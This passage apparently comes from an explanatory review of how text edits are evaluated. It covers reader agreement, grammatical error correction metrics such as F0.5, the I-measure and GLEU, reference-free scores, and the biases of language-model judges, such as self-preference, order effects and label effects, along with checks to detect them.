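### What low agreement means

Readers may disagree about a pair because the two versions are equally good. Careful readers who have to choose one should then agree only about half the time, so low agreement may be the correct result for a neutral change. It doesn't necessarily mean that the readers were careless or that the question is too subjective to answer. Readers may also disagree because they have stable but different tastes. Miletić and Falk found that some of their readers clearly favoured the human versions on trustworthiness and authenticity, while others strongly favoured the model's.

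An evaluator can distinguish these cases by showing readers some pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and by including pairs in which one version has an obvious fault.

| Cause of disagreement | Same pair shown again | Pairs with an obvious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Careless readers | They often change their answers | They often miss the fault |
| Equally good versions | They often change their answers or report a tie | They find the fault |
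| Different tastes | They mostly repeat their answers | They find the fault |

Real results will be less tidy, because a reader may become less careful as the day goes on. The checks are still more useful than a single agreement score. If an evaluator discards pairs on which readers disagree, they will also discard many neutral changes, and the editor will seem to make a difference more often than it does.

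High agreement doesn't prove that readers are right either. For example, they might all prefer the misleading "until noon" to "until about noon".

### Authors, experts and other readers

Authors know what they meant, but they are poor judges of whether their own revisions helped. The business students gave higher ratings to résumés they had changed more, and the editors in Hazra and colleagues' experiment became more confident about acceptance after editing, whichever kind of abstract they started with. Authors can also be satisfied with a text that has lost something they valued. Heavy chatbot users told Abdulhai and colleagues that their essays were less in their own voice, but they were still satisfied with them.

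Some experts look for different things than less experienced people do. When Hazra and colleagues' editors didn't know the source, those with doctorates changed GPT-4o's abstracts more than the published ones, while those with bachelor's or master's degrees changed the published ones more. The amount of editing doesn't show whether the doctoral editors saw faults that others missed or disliked a style that would not have troubled most readers.

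People's general opinions about AI also don't predict their choices. The five readers Miletić and Falk interviewed mostly had negative views of AI writing, yet the readers as a group slightly preferred the edited paragraphs. Most had tried to guess which version came from the model, using clues such as punctuation and repeated words. Removing the labels may therefore not keep a comparison blind, so it helps to ask readers afterwards which version they thought was edited.

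The best evaluators are the text's intended readers, even if they know little about writing. Residents who read one version of the caretaker's notice can say when they expect the water to come back on, even though they can't say whether the caretaker meant "about noon". If readers of the edited version plan to run a bath at noon, the caretaker can explain why that is a problem.

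## Do automatic scores treat unedited text fairly?

Asking readers to compare versions is slow and expensive, so developers of editing systems rely mostly on automatic scores. Researchers first questioned whether these scores are fair to unedited text in grammatical error correction. Much of the evidence comes from the CoNLL-2014 shared task, a competition to correct 50 English essays by students at the National University of Singapore. Twelve teams published their systems' output, and researchers have since ranked those systems alongside the unedited essays. The unedited essays came last by the official score and second by another, while readers ranked them 11th in one experiment and fifth in another.

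### Why an untouched sentence scores zero

The official score compares an editor's changes with a human corrector's. An edit that matches the reference is a true positive (TP), and one that doesn't is a false positive (FP). A reference edit that the editor failed to make is a false negative (FN). From these counts come three figures:

- Precision: *P* = TP ÷ (TP + FP)
- Recall: *R* = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
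- F0.5 = 1.25*PR* ÷ (0.25*P* + *R*)

F0.5 gives precision twice the weight of recall, so wrong edits lower the score more than missed errors do. Two programs, M² and ERRANT, compute it and differ mainly in how they divide a rewritten sentence into edits.

Suppose a learner of English copies out a line of the caretaker's notice as "The water may runs brown for few minutes afterwards". The reference changes "runs" to "run" and adds "a" before "few". Four editors return these versions:

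| Version | TP | FP | FN | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched: The water may runs brown for few minutes afterwards | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only wrong edits: The water may runs browned for few minute afterwards | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One repair: The water may run brown for few minutes afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Two repairs, two wrong edits: The water may run browned for a few minute afterwards | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 |

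The untouched sentence and the one with only wrong edits both score zero, although the second is worse. Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, list this among ten weaknesses of the M² program. They also point out that F0.5 has no threshold above which a text has improved. The last version in the table scores 0.56, but a reader might well prefer the learner's original.

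An editor who leaves a faultless sentence unchanged adds nothing to any of the formula's three counts, so doing so helps the score only by avoiding false positives.

The M² program also does little to penalize edits that destroy the text. It can count the deletion of a long phrase as a single edit. In *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2015) therefore tried replacing every sentence in the essays with the letter X. The result scored 0.28, which would have placed sixth of 13.

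### Scoring improvement on the original

Felice and Briscoe proposed the I-measure, which compares the edited text with the original. It counts words instead of edits, which makes it possible to count true negatives (TN), the sound words that an editor leaves alone. It starts from a weighted accuracy:

*W* = (2TP + TN) ÷ (2TP + 2FP + TN + FN)

The weights make a repair worth more than leaving a sound word alone, and make a wrong change cost more than a missed error. (The full formula has a further term for faulty words that the editor replaces with other wrong words.) The next step is to compute *W* for both the edited text and the original:

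- If the edited text has the higher *W*, *I* = (*W* edited − *W* original) ÷ (1 − *W* original)
- If it has the lower *W*, *I* = *W* edited ÷ *W* original − 1

On the I-measure, a perfect correction scores 1, no change scores 0, and damage gives a negative score down to −1. However, a text with no errors scores 1 if it is left unchanged.

The learner's sentence has ten places to check, counting the gap where "a" belongs. Eight are correct and two are wrong, so *W* for the original is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80.

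| Version | TN | *W* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Only wrong edits | 6 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| One repair | 8 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Two repairs, two wrong edits | 6 | 0.71 | −0.11 |

The I-measure distinguishes the two versions that F0.5 could not, and it rates the last one slightly worse than the original. Under plain accuracy, that version would have tied with the original, since the editor fixed two words and spoiled two. Felice and Briscoe argue that keeping the original is better in such a case.

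Felice and Briscoe then rescored the 12 systems on 711 sentences from the essays, and only one, UFC, scored higher than the unedited text. UFC changed 19 words correctly and 7 wrongly, and left about 97% of the errors uncorrected. The official winner, CAMB, changed 386 words correctly and 641 wrongly, and came 12th of 13. The I-measure and F0.5 tended to rank the systems in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.53. Felice and Briscoe thought a system that fixes few errors but reliably improves the text would serve users better.

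### Where readers put the unedited essays

In *Human Evaluation of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and Gillian (2015) included the unedited essays as a thirteenth system to find out which ranking was closer to human judgment. Eight native English speakers with backgrounds in linguistics ranked up to five versions of a sentence at a time. They saw the surrounding sentences, with the edits highlighted, and decided for themselves what counted as better.

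Readers ranked the unedited essays 11th, ahead of two systems, NTHU and IPN. They therefore judged that these systems' edits had made the essays worse overall, though NTHU had come fifth on the official score. When readers had a preference, they chose the unedited sentence over NTHU's version 57% of the time and over IPN's 78% of the time. The exact rank of the unedited essays is uncertain, because several systems had scores close to theirs and a second ranking method put them tenth.

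The I-measure's ranking had a correlation of −0.15 with the readers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for F0.5. It scored the output of AMU, the readers' favourite system, as worse than the unedited text, but readers preferred AMU's version in 68% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Only about 40% of AMU's edits matched a reference, so either many of the others must have been harmless or good, or the repairs must have mattered much more to readers than the mistakes did. The I-measure doubles the penalty for every unmatched edit, which is reasonable only if those edits are wrong.

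Grundkiewicz and colleagues got their best correlation with readers' judgments, 0.76, by giving precision even more weight than F0.5 does. They chose that weight by trying many on the same 13 rankings, so it might not work as well elsewhere. A 2018 reanalysis of the same human judgments, cited in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024), found the I-measure the most robust of the scores compared.

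Napoles and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and proposed another score, GLEU. They adapted it from BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the runs of one to four words that an output shares with a reference. BLEU put the unedited essays second, because most of a learner's words also appear in the corrected version. GLEU gives extra credit for runs that appear in the reference but not in the original. It can also subtract a penalty, with an adjustable weight λ, for runs kept from the original that the reference removed:

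credit for runs of *n* words = runs that match the reference + matching runs that are new − λ × runs that should have gone

GLEU divides the credit at each of the four run lengths by a total count of runs, takes the geometric mean of the results, and lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. The learner's unedited sentence would get a fair amount of credit because eight of its nine words are in the reference.

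| Ranking | Place of the unedited essays (of 13) |
|---|---|
| F0.5 | 13th |
| I-measure | 2nd |
| BLEU | 2nd |
| GLEU with λ = 0 | 5th |
| GLEU with λ = 0.1 | 13th |
| Readers, Grundkiewicz and colleagues | 11th |
| Readers, Napoles and colleagues | 5th |

With its penalty λ set to zero, GLEU had a correlation of 0.56 with the readers in Napoles and colleagues' experiment, compared with 0.43 for F0.5 and about zero for the I-measure. It also ranked the unedited essays fifth, as the readers did. But Napoles and colleagues preferred that setting because it agreed best with those same readers, and raising λ to only 0.1 moved the unedited essays to last place.

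The two groups of judges disagreed about as much as the scores did. In one experiment, 2 of the 12 systems ranked below the unedited text, and in the other, 8 did. Napoles and colleagues showed their three judges a human correction, while Grundkiewicz and colleagues did not show one to their eight, but we can't tell from either experiment whether that caused the disagreement. Grundkiewicz and colleagues' judges also differed among themselves, with one ranking the unedited essays fifth and another ranking them 12th.

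### Valid edits that count as errors

A reference gives one way to correct a sentence, but most sentences can be corrected in many ways. Napoles and colleagues give the example of a student who left out a verb in "We may in actual fact communicating". Both human correctors wrote "may in actual fact be communicating". One system wrote "may be in actual fact communicating" and scored zero, the same as if it had left the sentence unchanged, although judges ranked its version first. Another system scored 0.39 for correcting a misspelling, although it left the verb out and introduced the phrase "a fake accounts".

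Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, estimated how many corrections a reference set would need to cover. They asked crowd workers to correct 52 learner sentences of up to 15 words, making changes only where necessary. From the variety of answers, they estimated that a sentence has 1,351 different corrections on average. About nine common ones account for 58% of what people would write, and the rest are each rare. Other workers judged even the rarest corrections valid 78% of the time, so the number of valid corrections is probably somewhat lower, but still far more than anyone could collect.

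An editor who always produced a valid correction, chosen as a person would choose it, would therefore get an F0.5 of only 0.42 against two references. Two real systems had scored higher with few edits, mostly of kinds that have only one or two possible answers. If a noun should be plural, nearly every corrector will write the same word, but a badly chosen verb might have a dozen good replacements.

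Choshen and Abend show when it pays a system to leave a suspicious phrase alone. Let *d* be the probability that the phrase really is an error, *c* the probability that the system can correct it validly, and *v* the probability that the references include a given valid correction. Leaving the phrase alone earns a higher expected reward than editing it if

*c* × *v* < 1 − *d*

Suppose a system is 70% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of correcting it validly. If the references cover 40% of valid corrections, an edit has a 24% chance of being scored as correct, while leaving the phrase alone has a 30% chance. With these incomplete references, the system scores better on average by doing nothing, even though editing is twice as likely to be right.

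The systems of the time made fewer large edits than human correctors. The humans changed six words in 36 of the sentences, while no system did so in more than 5. To test whether having few references was part of the cause, Choshen and Abend had a program choose the best-scoring of 100 candidate corrections for each sentence. As they gave it more references, it chose versions with more changes. This shows that scoring against few references favours output with fewer changes. It doesn't show that this fully explains why the systems changed so little, since nobody retrained a system.

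F0.5 can therefore be unfair to unedited text and favour editors who change very little. Leaving the text unchanged gets the lowest score, and the safest way to improve on that is to make a few obvious corrections. F0.5 also doesn't distinguish neutral changes from harmful ones. If the reference for the caretaker's notice keeps "about noon", changing it to "around noon" and deleting "about" each count as one false positive.

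The bias towards inaction is stronger when the writing is already competent. Human correctors leave most sound sentences as they are, so the original wording is the only version the references nearly always include. A rewording that readers liked just as much would count as an error. This penalty is useful if the task is only to correct errors, but the scores will be too low for a good editor whose client has asked for a heavier edit.

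### Minimal and fluency references

References can also differ in how much their authors were willing to change. A minimal reference corrects the errors and keeps everything else, while a fluency reference makes the sentence sound natural. For the learner's sentence they might be:

- *Minimal*: The water may run brown for a few minutes afterwards.
- *Fluency*: Afterwards, the water may be brown for a few minutes.

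If the first sentence is the reference, an editor who produces the second will be scored as making several false positives, and if the roles are swapped, the editor will be scored as missing several edits. Evaluators who choose references are therefore also choosing a level of edit, whether or not they realise it. Choshen and Abend point out that fluency references also make the coverage problem worse, because a sentence has even more fluent rewrites than minimal corrections.

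Kobayashi and colleagues compared experts' minimal and fluency corrections with the output of modern systems. Their dataset, SEEDA, covers 200 sets of corrections to the CoNLL-2014 essays. Three native speakers ranked both kinds of expert correction alongside the unedited text and the output of 11 neural systems and GPT-3.5. The fluency corrections came first, GPT-3.5 second, the minimal corrections fifth, and the unedited text last by a wide margin.

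The annotators also judged the edits separately, and the unedited text came last there too. That was inevitable because the researchers turned these judgments into F0.5 scores. When ranking whole sentences, however, the annotators could have preferred the original, and they still put it last. Correction had clearly improved a great deal since 2015, when readers ranked unedited text above several systems.

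But only 136 of the 1,312 sentences in these essays needed no correction, by Choshen and Abend's count. Readers who prefer almost any competent correction to a faulty sentence may still prefer that a sound sentence be left alone. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026), which proposes another automatic score, acknowledges that tests on SEEDA provide only limited evidence about texts with few errors and writers who aren't learners.

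The two ways of judging sometimes gave different results for the same sentence. In a sentence with several mistakes, one student had asked whether people with a hereditary disease should keep it secret or inform their relatives. A system changed the end to "keep it a secret from their relatives". This version tied for first when annotators judged the edits one by one but came last when they ranked whole sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues attributed the difference to fluency and naturalness in context, but the edit had also removed the option of informing relatives.

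### The untouched translation as a baseline

Automatic post-editing, in which one system corrects another's machine translations, raises a similar problem. Shared tasks use the uncorrected translation as a baseline, as *IndicQE-APE* does. The references are often corrected versions of that same translation, so the baseline is close to them.

An average score can still hide how an editor reached it. Suppose two post-editors each work on 100 sentences, and every improvement or degradation is the same size:

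| Post-editor | Improved | Worsened | Unchanged or neutral | Net gain | Improved, as a share of sentences made better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12 | 2 | 86 | +10 | 86% |
| Bold | 45 | 35 | 20 | +10 | 56% |

Both editors beat the baseline by the same amount, but the bold editor makes more than a third of the text worse. A client who will check every sentence might accept that, but one who will publish the result unread should not. An automatic count of improved and worsened sentences still depends on whether the references include the valid edits.

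### Scores without references

The older scores have become much less useful for evaluating language models, because fluent rewrites rarely match a reference. On SEEDA, ERRANT's F0.5 has a moderate positive correlation with readers' rankings of ordinary correction systems. When Kobayashi and colleagues added GPT-3.5 and the human fluency corrections, the correlation fell to about −0.5. Readers liked these versions best, but their many unmatched edits lowered their F0.5 scores.

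Some of the disagreement comes from how evaluators combine scores. An average lets one large difference outweigh many small ones, whereas human rankings usually come from counting which version wins each comparison. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction*, converted automatic scores into wins and losses and ranked systems by them. ERRANT's correlation with the edit-based human ranking rose from 0.69 to 0.88 on ordinary systems. With the fluent rewrites included, the correlation was still −0.37, so changing how scores are combined doesn't solve the problem of missing references.

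Newer scores estimate quality from the original and the edited sentence, without references. SOME, for example, uses a small language model trained on human ratings of grammar, fluency and preserved meaning. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained a similar model, RM-EVAL, on SEEDA's human preferences. The table shows how often several scores gave the higher rating to the sentence the annotators chose, with fluent rewrites included.

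| Score | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| ERRANT | 47% |
| M² | 50% |
| GLEU | 61% |
| SOME | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| RM-EVAL | 84% |

The two F0.5 programs performed at about chance level. RM-EVAL had an advantage over GPT-5 because it was trained on other judgments from the same dataset, made by the same three annotators. Wu and colleagues split the data by pair, so different corrections of the same sentence could appear in both the training and test sets.

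In another test, RM-EVAL steered a small model as it wrote corrections, and GPT-5 chose the steered versions over the ordinary ones 64% of the time, but nobody counted needless edits. Choshen and Abend had worried that systems trained to match too few reference corrections would correct too little. A system trained on a score that rewards fluent rewriting could instead edit too much.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, trained their score, SURE, to check whether a fluent sentence corrects the original. Three language models compared pairs of corrections, and the researchers kept the pairs on which all three agreed. They also trained SURE to predict whether the correction had removed each marked error. When fluent rewrites were included, SURE correlated at about 0.97 with human rankings of systems, while ERRANT correlated at about −0.6.

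SURE was much less accurate when the two corrections were similar in style. It matched human preferences in about 73% of comparisons between a rewrite and a more traditional correction, but in only about 58% of those between two rewrites and 60% of those between two traditional corrections. Much of its success may therefore come from scoring rewrites higher, since these readers usually preferred them. Each of its training sentences also had at least two errors, so its training included no sentences that were already sound.

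A score without references can at least be applied to both the original and the edited text, as Kobayashi and colleagues note, but it is unclear whether comparing the two results would show if editing helped. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), which tries to make language models correct less, still relies mainly on ERRANT, explaining that nobody yet knows how reference-free scores respond to over-correction. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) uses five scores and reports significant limitations in the two that need no reference.

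The usual way of testing automatic scores doesn't show whether they treat unedited text fairly. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend removing the unedited text before comparing a score's rankings with people's. On SEEDA, the unedited text comes last in both rankings, so including it makes nearly every score look good and raises ERRANT's correlation from 0.70 to 0.93. Removing it makes the comparison between scores fairer, but the test then doesn't measure how a score rates text that an editor has left alone.

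One possible safeguard is to score meaning separately. *Reference-less Measure of Faithfulness for Grammatical Error Correction* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) proposes USIM, which compares diagrams of who does what in the original and the correction. One student wrote that a good student must work hard "to get the iede". A human correction ending "to get the idea" scored 0.71, and a system's version ending "to get on" scored 0.33, although the human had changed more words. An unedited sentence matches itself perfectly, so USIM alone would favour leaving the text unedited. Choshen and Abend intended it to be used with a grammar score, and an evaluator who combines the two has to decide how large a gain in fluency justifies a possible change of meaning.

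### Professional edits to published papers

Most of this research concerns single sentences by language learners. *Towards Automated Document Revision* (Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses writing that was already competent. Its collection, TETRA, contains the abstracts and introductions of 64 published papers on language technology. Three professional editors independently revised every text and labelled their edits by purpose, such as clarity, style or consistency. More than half of the edits in a sample went beyond the usual scope of grammar and fluency correction.

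The editors agreed poorly on where to make changes, with an overlap of only 0.32. When two or more edited the same passage, they gave the edit the same label 83% of the time. Either each editor missed many problems that the others saw, or many of the edits were optional. TETRA's data don't show which, because no one judged whether the changes helped. In both cases, one editor's version would be a poor reference for another's. Mita and colleagues note that this is why similarity scores have failed for document revision.

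They instead tested whether a model could identify the revised version when two passages differed by a single edit. GPT-4 was often close to chance with a basic prompt and usually did better when told what to look for. BERT, a much smaller model trained on TETRA's other papers, was right 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of edit.

The test assumes that every professional edit is an improvement, so the untouched passage is always the wrong answer. An evaluator that can't judge quality could still get a perfect score by recognising the habits of these three editors. Mita and colleagues checked for this by adding artificial grammatical errors to the original passages and shuffling some sentences. BERT picked the original over the damaged version 96% of the time, so it had learned something about quality. But this check doesn't show whether BERT can detect a needless edit by a competent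 editor, because such an edit doesn't break the grammar.

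## Can a language model judge whether an edit helped?

A model judge can read the original, the edited version and the client's instructions, and it doesn't need a reference, so it should be able to credit valid edits that automatic scores miss. In tests, model judges are fairly good at telling whether an editor followed an instruction, but much worse at choosing between two competent versions. Some also favour prose like their own, which is a particular problem when a model has done the editing.

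### Judging revisions of scientific paragraphs

Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, compared how model judges, automatic scores and people rated the same edits. They took 258 paragraphs from scientific papers, each with two alternative revision instructions, and had six models carry out the instructions. Ten researchers then compared 1,548 pairs of revisions, recording whether each version followed the instruction, whether they would accept it in their own paper, and which version they preferred.

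Two people judged 129 of the pairs, which made it possible to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.54 for following the instruction and 0.55 for acceptability, but only 0.33 for preference. Because the researchers often disagreed with each other, no judge could match their preferences very closely.

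Every paragraph came with an instruction to change something, so leaving it alone was a failure. Yet nearly all the similarity scores were higher for the unedited paragraphs than for any model's revisions. BLEU, for instance, was 66.0 for the unedited text and 51.7 for the best model. It was also slightly higher for CoEdIT-XL, a small editing model that mostly fixed grammar or deleted too much, than for GPT-4o, although the researchers preferred CoEdIT-XL's version in only 3% of its comparisons and GPT-4o's in 58%.

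Five of the models also acted as judges. The table shows how often several methods gave the same verdict as the researchers, who could prefer either version or neither.

| Method | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge choosing between two versions | 56% | 0.25 |
| ParaPLUIE | 55% | 0.22 |
| GLEU | 50% | 0.14 |
| Model judge scoring each version separately | 44% | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 41% | −0.01 |
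| Random answers | 33% | 0.00 |

ParaPLUIE measures how much more likely a small language model is to answer "yes" than "no" when prompted with whether the revision is a paraphrase of the original. ROUGE-L measures how much the revision's wording overlaps with that of a human revision.

The judges that chose between versions agreed with the researchers most often, 82% of the time, on the 530 pairs in which only one version followed the instruction. Their overall agreement rate of 56% implies that they agreed only about half the time on the other 789 pairs for which the researchers had a preference. In 214 of those pairs, both versions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, and similarity scores picked the acceptable one more often than the judges did. In the other 575, both versions were acceptable, and no method did well.

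When asked about each revision directly, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 85% of the time on whether the revision followed the instruction at least loosely, and 77% of the time on whether it was acceptable. The 77% is hard to interpret without knowing how many revisions the researchers accepted. If they also accepted 77%, a judge that approved every revision would agree with them just as often.

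Showing the judges the authors' own revision as a reference made almost no difference. Agreement went from 56.4% to 56.3% when they chose between versions, and from 43.6% to 45.7% when they scored each one separately.

Jourdan and colleagues recommend combining a small language model, which checks whether the edit follows the instruction, with ParaPLUIE, which checks whether it keeps the meaning. For closer cases, they add GLEU and SARI, which compare the edit with both the original and a human revision. The combination uses each method for what it does best, but they report results only for the separate parts.

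The hybrid is also untested on writing that needs no change, because every pair contained two edits and none included the original. There is reason for caution here, since four of the five judges most often chose the revisions by Mistral 7B, which changed the most text but which the researchers ranked fifth of six. The judges may have been biased towards heavy editing, whereas the similarity scores are biased towards light editing.

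Later work has found a similar gap between judging how well a text follows instructions and judging how well it is written. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model judge and human reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts. Agreement between the model and the humans, measured by kappa, was 0.54 on which text followed the instructions better and 0.08 on which was better written. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined five collections of human preferences about writing and found that the leading models of the time were close to chance at predicting them.

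### When the judge shares the editor's taste

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models recognise their own writing and prefer it. Models that were better at recognising it also favoured it more, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Guey and Bougault's *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wenda Xu and colleagues, which found that the bias grows when a model repeatedly refines its own output.

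This makes judging a model's edits circular. An editing model tends to replace an author's wording with wording that it finds more natural. A judge with similar training may find the same wording more natural and rate it higher for that reason. Its approval then shows that the two models have the same taste, and says little about whether readers are better off. In simple terms,

apparent gain = real gain + *s* × movement towards the judge's preferred style

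where *s* is how strongly the judge rewards that style. An editor who makes only neutral changes has a real gain of zero, but still scores well if the changes all move the text in the right direction. Hiding which version is the edit removes the revision bias that people show, but it doesn't remove this bias, because the style is in the text itself.

Model judges tend to score human writing higher after a model has edited it. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), several judges rated model-rewritten emails higher than the human originals. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), partial polishing by a model raised the average score that model reviewers gave human papers from 5.69 to 5.94. These results don't prove bias, because the rewrites may have been better. To find out whether they were, an evaluator needs people to compare the same originals and rewrites blind.

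Some of the apparent self-preference comes from differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models select sets of story ingredients, then rate their own and each other's selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge rated its selections highly too. The researchers then adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. After these changes, they found no self-preference in the average scores.

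However, all the models chose from the same 200 ready-made sentences, so judges couldn't favor a model's own prose style. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three models each wrote 30 texts and rated the writing quality of all 90 on a ten-point scale. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. The expected scores account for how strict the judge was and how good the writer's texts generally were. Some recent judges therefore still show self-preference, but an evaluator can't assume that every model does.

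Using a judge from a different company than the editing model may not prevent bias. In *Voice Under Revision*, models from three companies rewrote personal stories, and all of them shifted the measured features of style in the same direction. A judge could favour this shared style without favouring its own model family in particular.

One shared bias may be a preference for confident wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers to sound more or less certain while keeping the scientific content. Model reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the reviewers may partly have been penalising prose overloaded with hedges. But *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple,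 2026) cites a study in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A judge with that bias could easily prefer the caretaker's notice with "about noon" changed to "noon".

### Fixes that a program can check

Guey and Bougault avoided the circularity by using a program to decide which fixes were valid. They had models answer prompts containing rules that software can check, such as writing in capital letters or using no commas. When a draft broke a rule, they found a small edit that fixed the violation without breaking any other rule. They then offered this edit to the model that had written the draft, in the same conversation, and to a model from a different family that had not seen the draft. If a model were biased toward its own writing, it would reject more of the fixes than the other model did.

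The test covered 85 drafts and four model families. Authors rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes and newcomers rejected 20.4%. The gap of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no detectable self-preference. However, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the newcomers varied in strictness. They rejected between 9% and 44% of the fixes, depending on whose drafts they were judging, while the authors' rates were all between 14% and 18%.

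This result doesn't settle questions of style. A program can check whether a text contains a comma, but not whether "discoloured" is better than "brown" in a hallway notice. A judge's own taste has much more influence over that choice, and Guey and Bougault say they didn't test it. They also studied whether models resist corrections to their own drafts, whereas in the circular case the judge may be too willing to approve edits that make someone else's text sound like its own. Every edit in the main test was valid, so the test could not detect a judge that accepts bad edits.

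Even a valid fix could make the writing worse. One model rejected an edit that added a required name to a limerick, because the edit broke the rhyme scheme. The program correctly counted the edit as satisfying the rule, but a reader might well have rejected it too. The four models were also deliberately chosen to be fairly weak, because stronger models break too few of these rules to provide enough drafts.

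### Swap the order of the versions

An evaluator can run four checks on a judge before trusting it with real edits. The simplest is to show each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs this way and had to choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position both times, and so changed its winner, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%, which is no better than choosing at random.

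Order effects are likely to be worse when a judge compares competent text with a lightly edited version, because the two will usually be close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had judges compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand, and found order effects mostly in pairs that were close in difficulty.

A judge fails this check if reversing the order of the two versions changes whether the edited versions or the originals win overall. It also fails if the reversal changes its choice in nearly half the pairs, or in pairs where one version has an obvious fault. If an otherwise sound judge changes its choice on a close pair, the evaluator can record a tie.

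*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured order bias by how far the win rate of the version shown first was from 50%. It found values from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A low value is not enough to show that a judge is reliable. A judge that answered at random would often change its choice when the order was swapped, but it would still score close to zero because it would pick each position about equally often.

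A check for position bias should use exactly the same prompt as the real evaluation. In the study by Jourdan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B chose the first version 54% of the time without a reference, but the second version 73% of the time with one. If the original always came first, the prompt with the reference would make almost any editor look useful.

Passing this check shows only that a judge is consistent. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, the judge was consistent on 83% of pairs when judging writing quality and 77% when judging instruction following, but it agreed with people much less about quality than about instruction following.

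### Show the same text twice

The judge can also compare two identical copies of a text, one labelled "original" and the other "revised". Each label should come first in half of the comparisons. The right answer is a tie, and a judge that has to choose should pick "revised" about half the time. Over 100 different texts, chance would rarely produce more than 60 choices for "revised", so a judge that exceeds 60 should be disqualified.

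A judge that notices when two copies match may still be swayed by labels when the texts differ slightly, so the evaluator should add pairs with a neutral change, such as "about noon" and "around noon". Tapwal and colleagues gave five small open models pairs of summaries that one model had paraphrased to mean the same thing. With a simple prompt, the judges almost never called the paired summaries equal, even without labels. When they had to write down evidence for each criterion and then score from those notes alone, they reported ties in 82% to 94% of cases.

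Another method is to have the judge score the same text in separate conversations, so it has nothing to compare the text with. Popov did this with four human-written texts, changing only the filename the judge saw. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a text about junior chess 0.77 points more when the filename named a rival model than when it named nobody, but gave a teaching assignment 0.11 points less. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so evaluators should test many texts and report how much the effect varies between them. A judge fails if the label alone changes scores by as much as the improvement the evaluator hopes to measure.

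Popov's later test included a filename ending in "_v2", the closest thing to a "revised" label, but the paper doesn't report the filename's average effect.

### Reverse the labels on real pairs

When two versions differ, the evaluator can show them with correct labels, with no labels and with the labels reversed. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) did this with 30 short pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many styles, and GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They asked 556 people and 13 models which version matched each style better. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

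| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models were evenly split between the two versions. With labels, they clearly preferred whichever version was labeled as human, and the labels affected them two and a half times as much as they affected the human judges. A judge fails if reversing the labels changes which version wins overall, as it did here.

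Labels that suggest one version is newer can have the same effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. These dates are a much stronger cue than "original" and "revised", so the size of the effect may not carry over to edits. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely mention such labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations can't replace this check.

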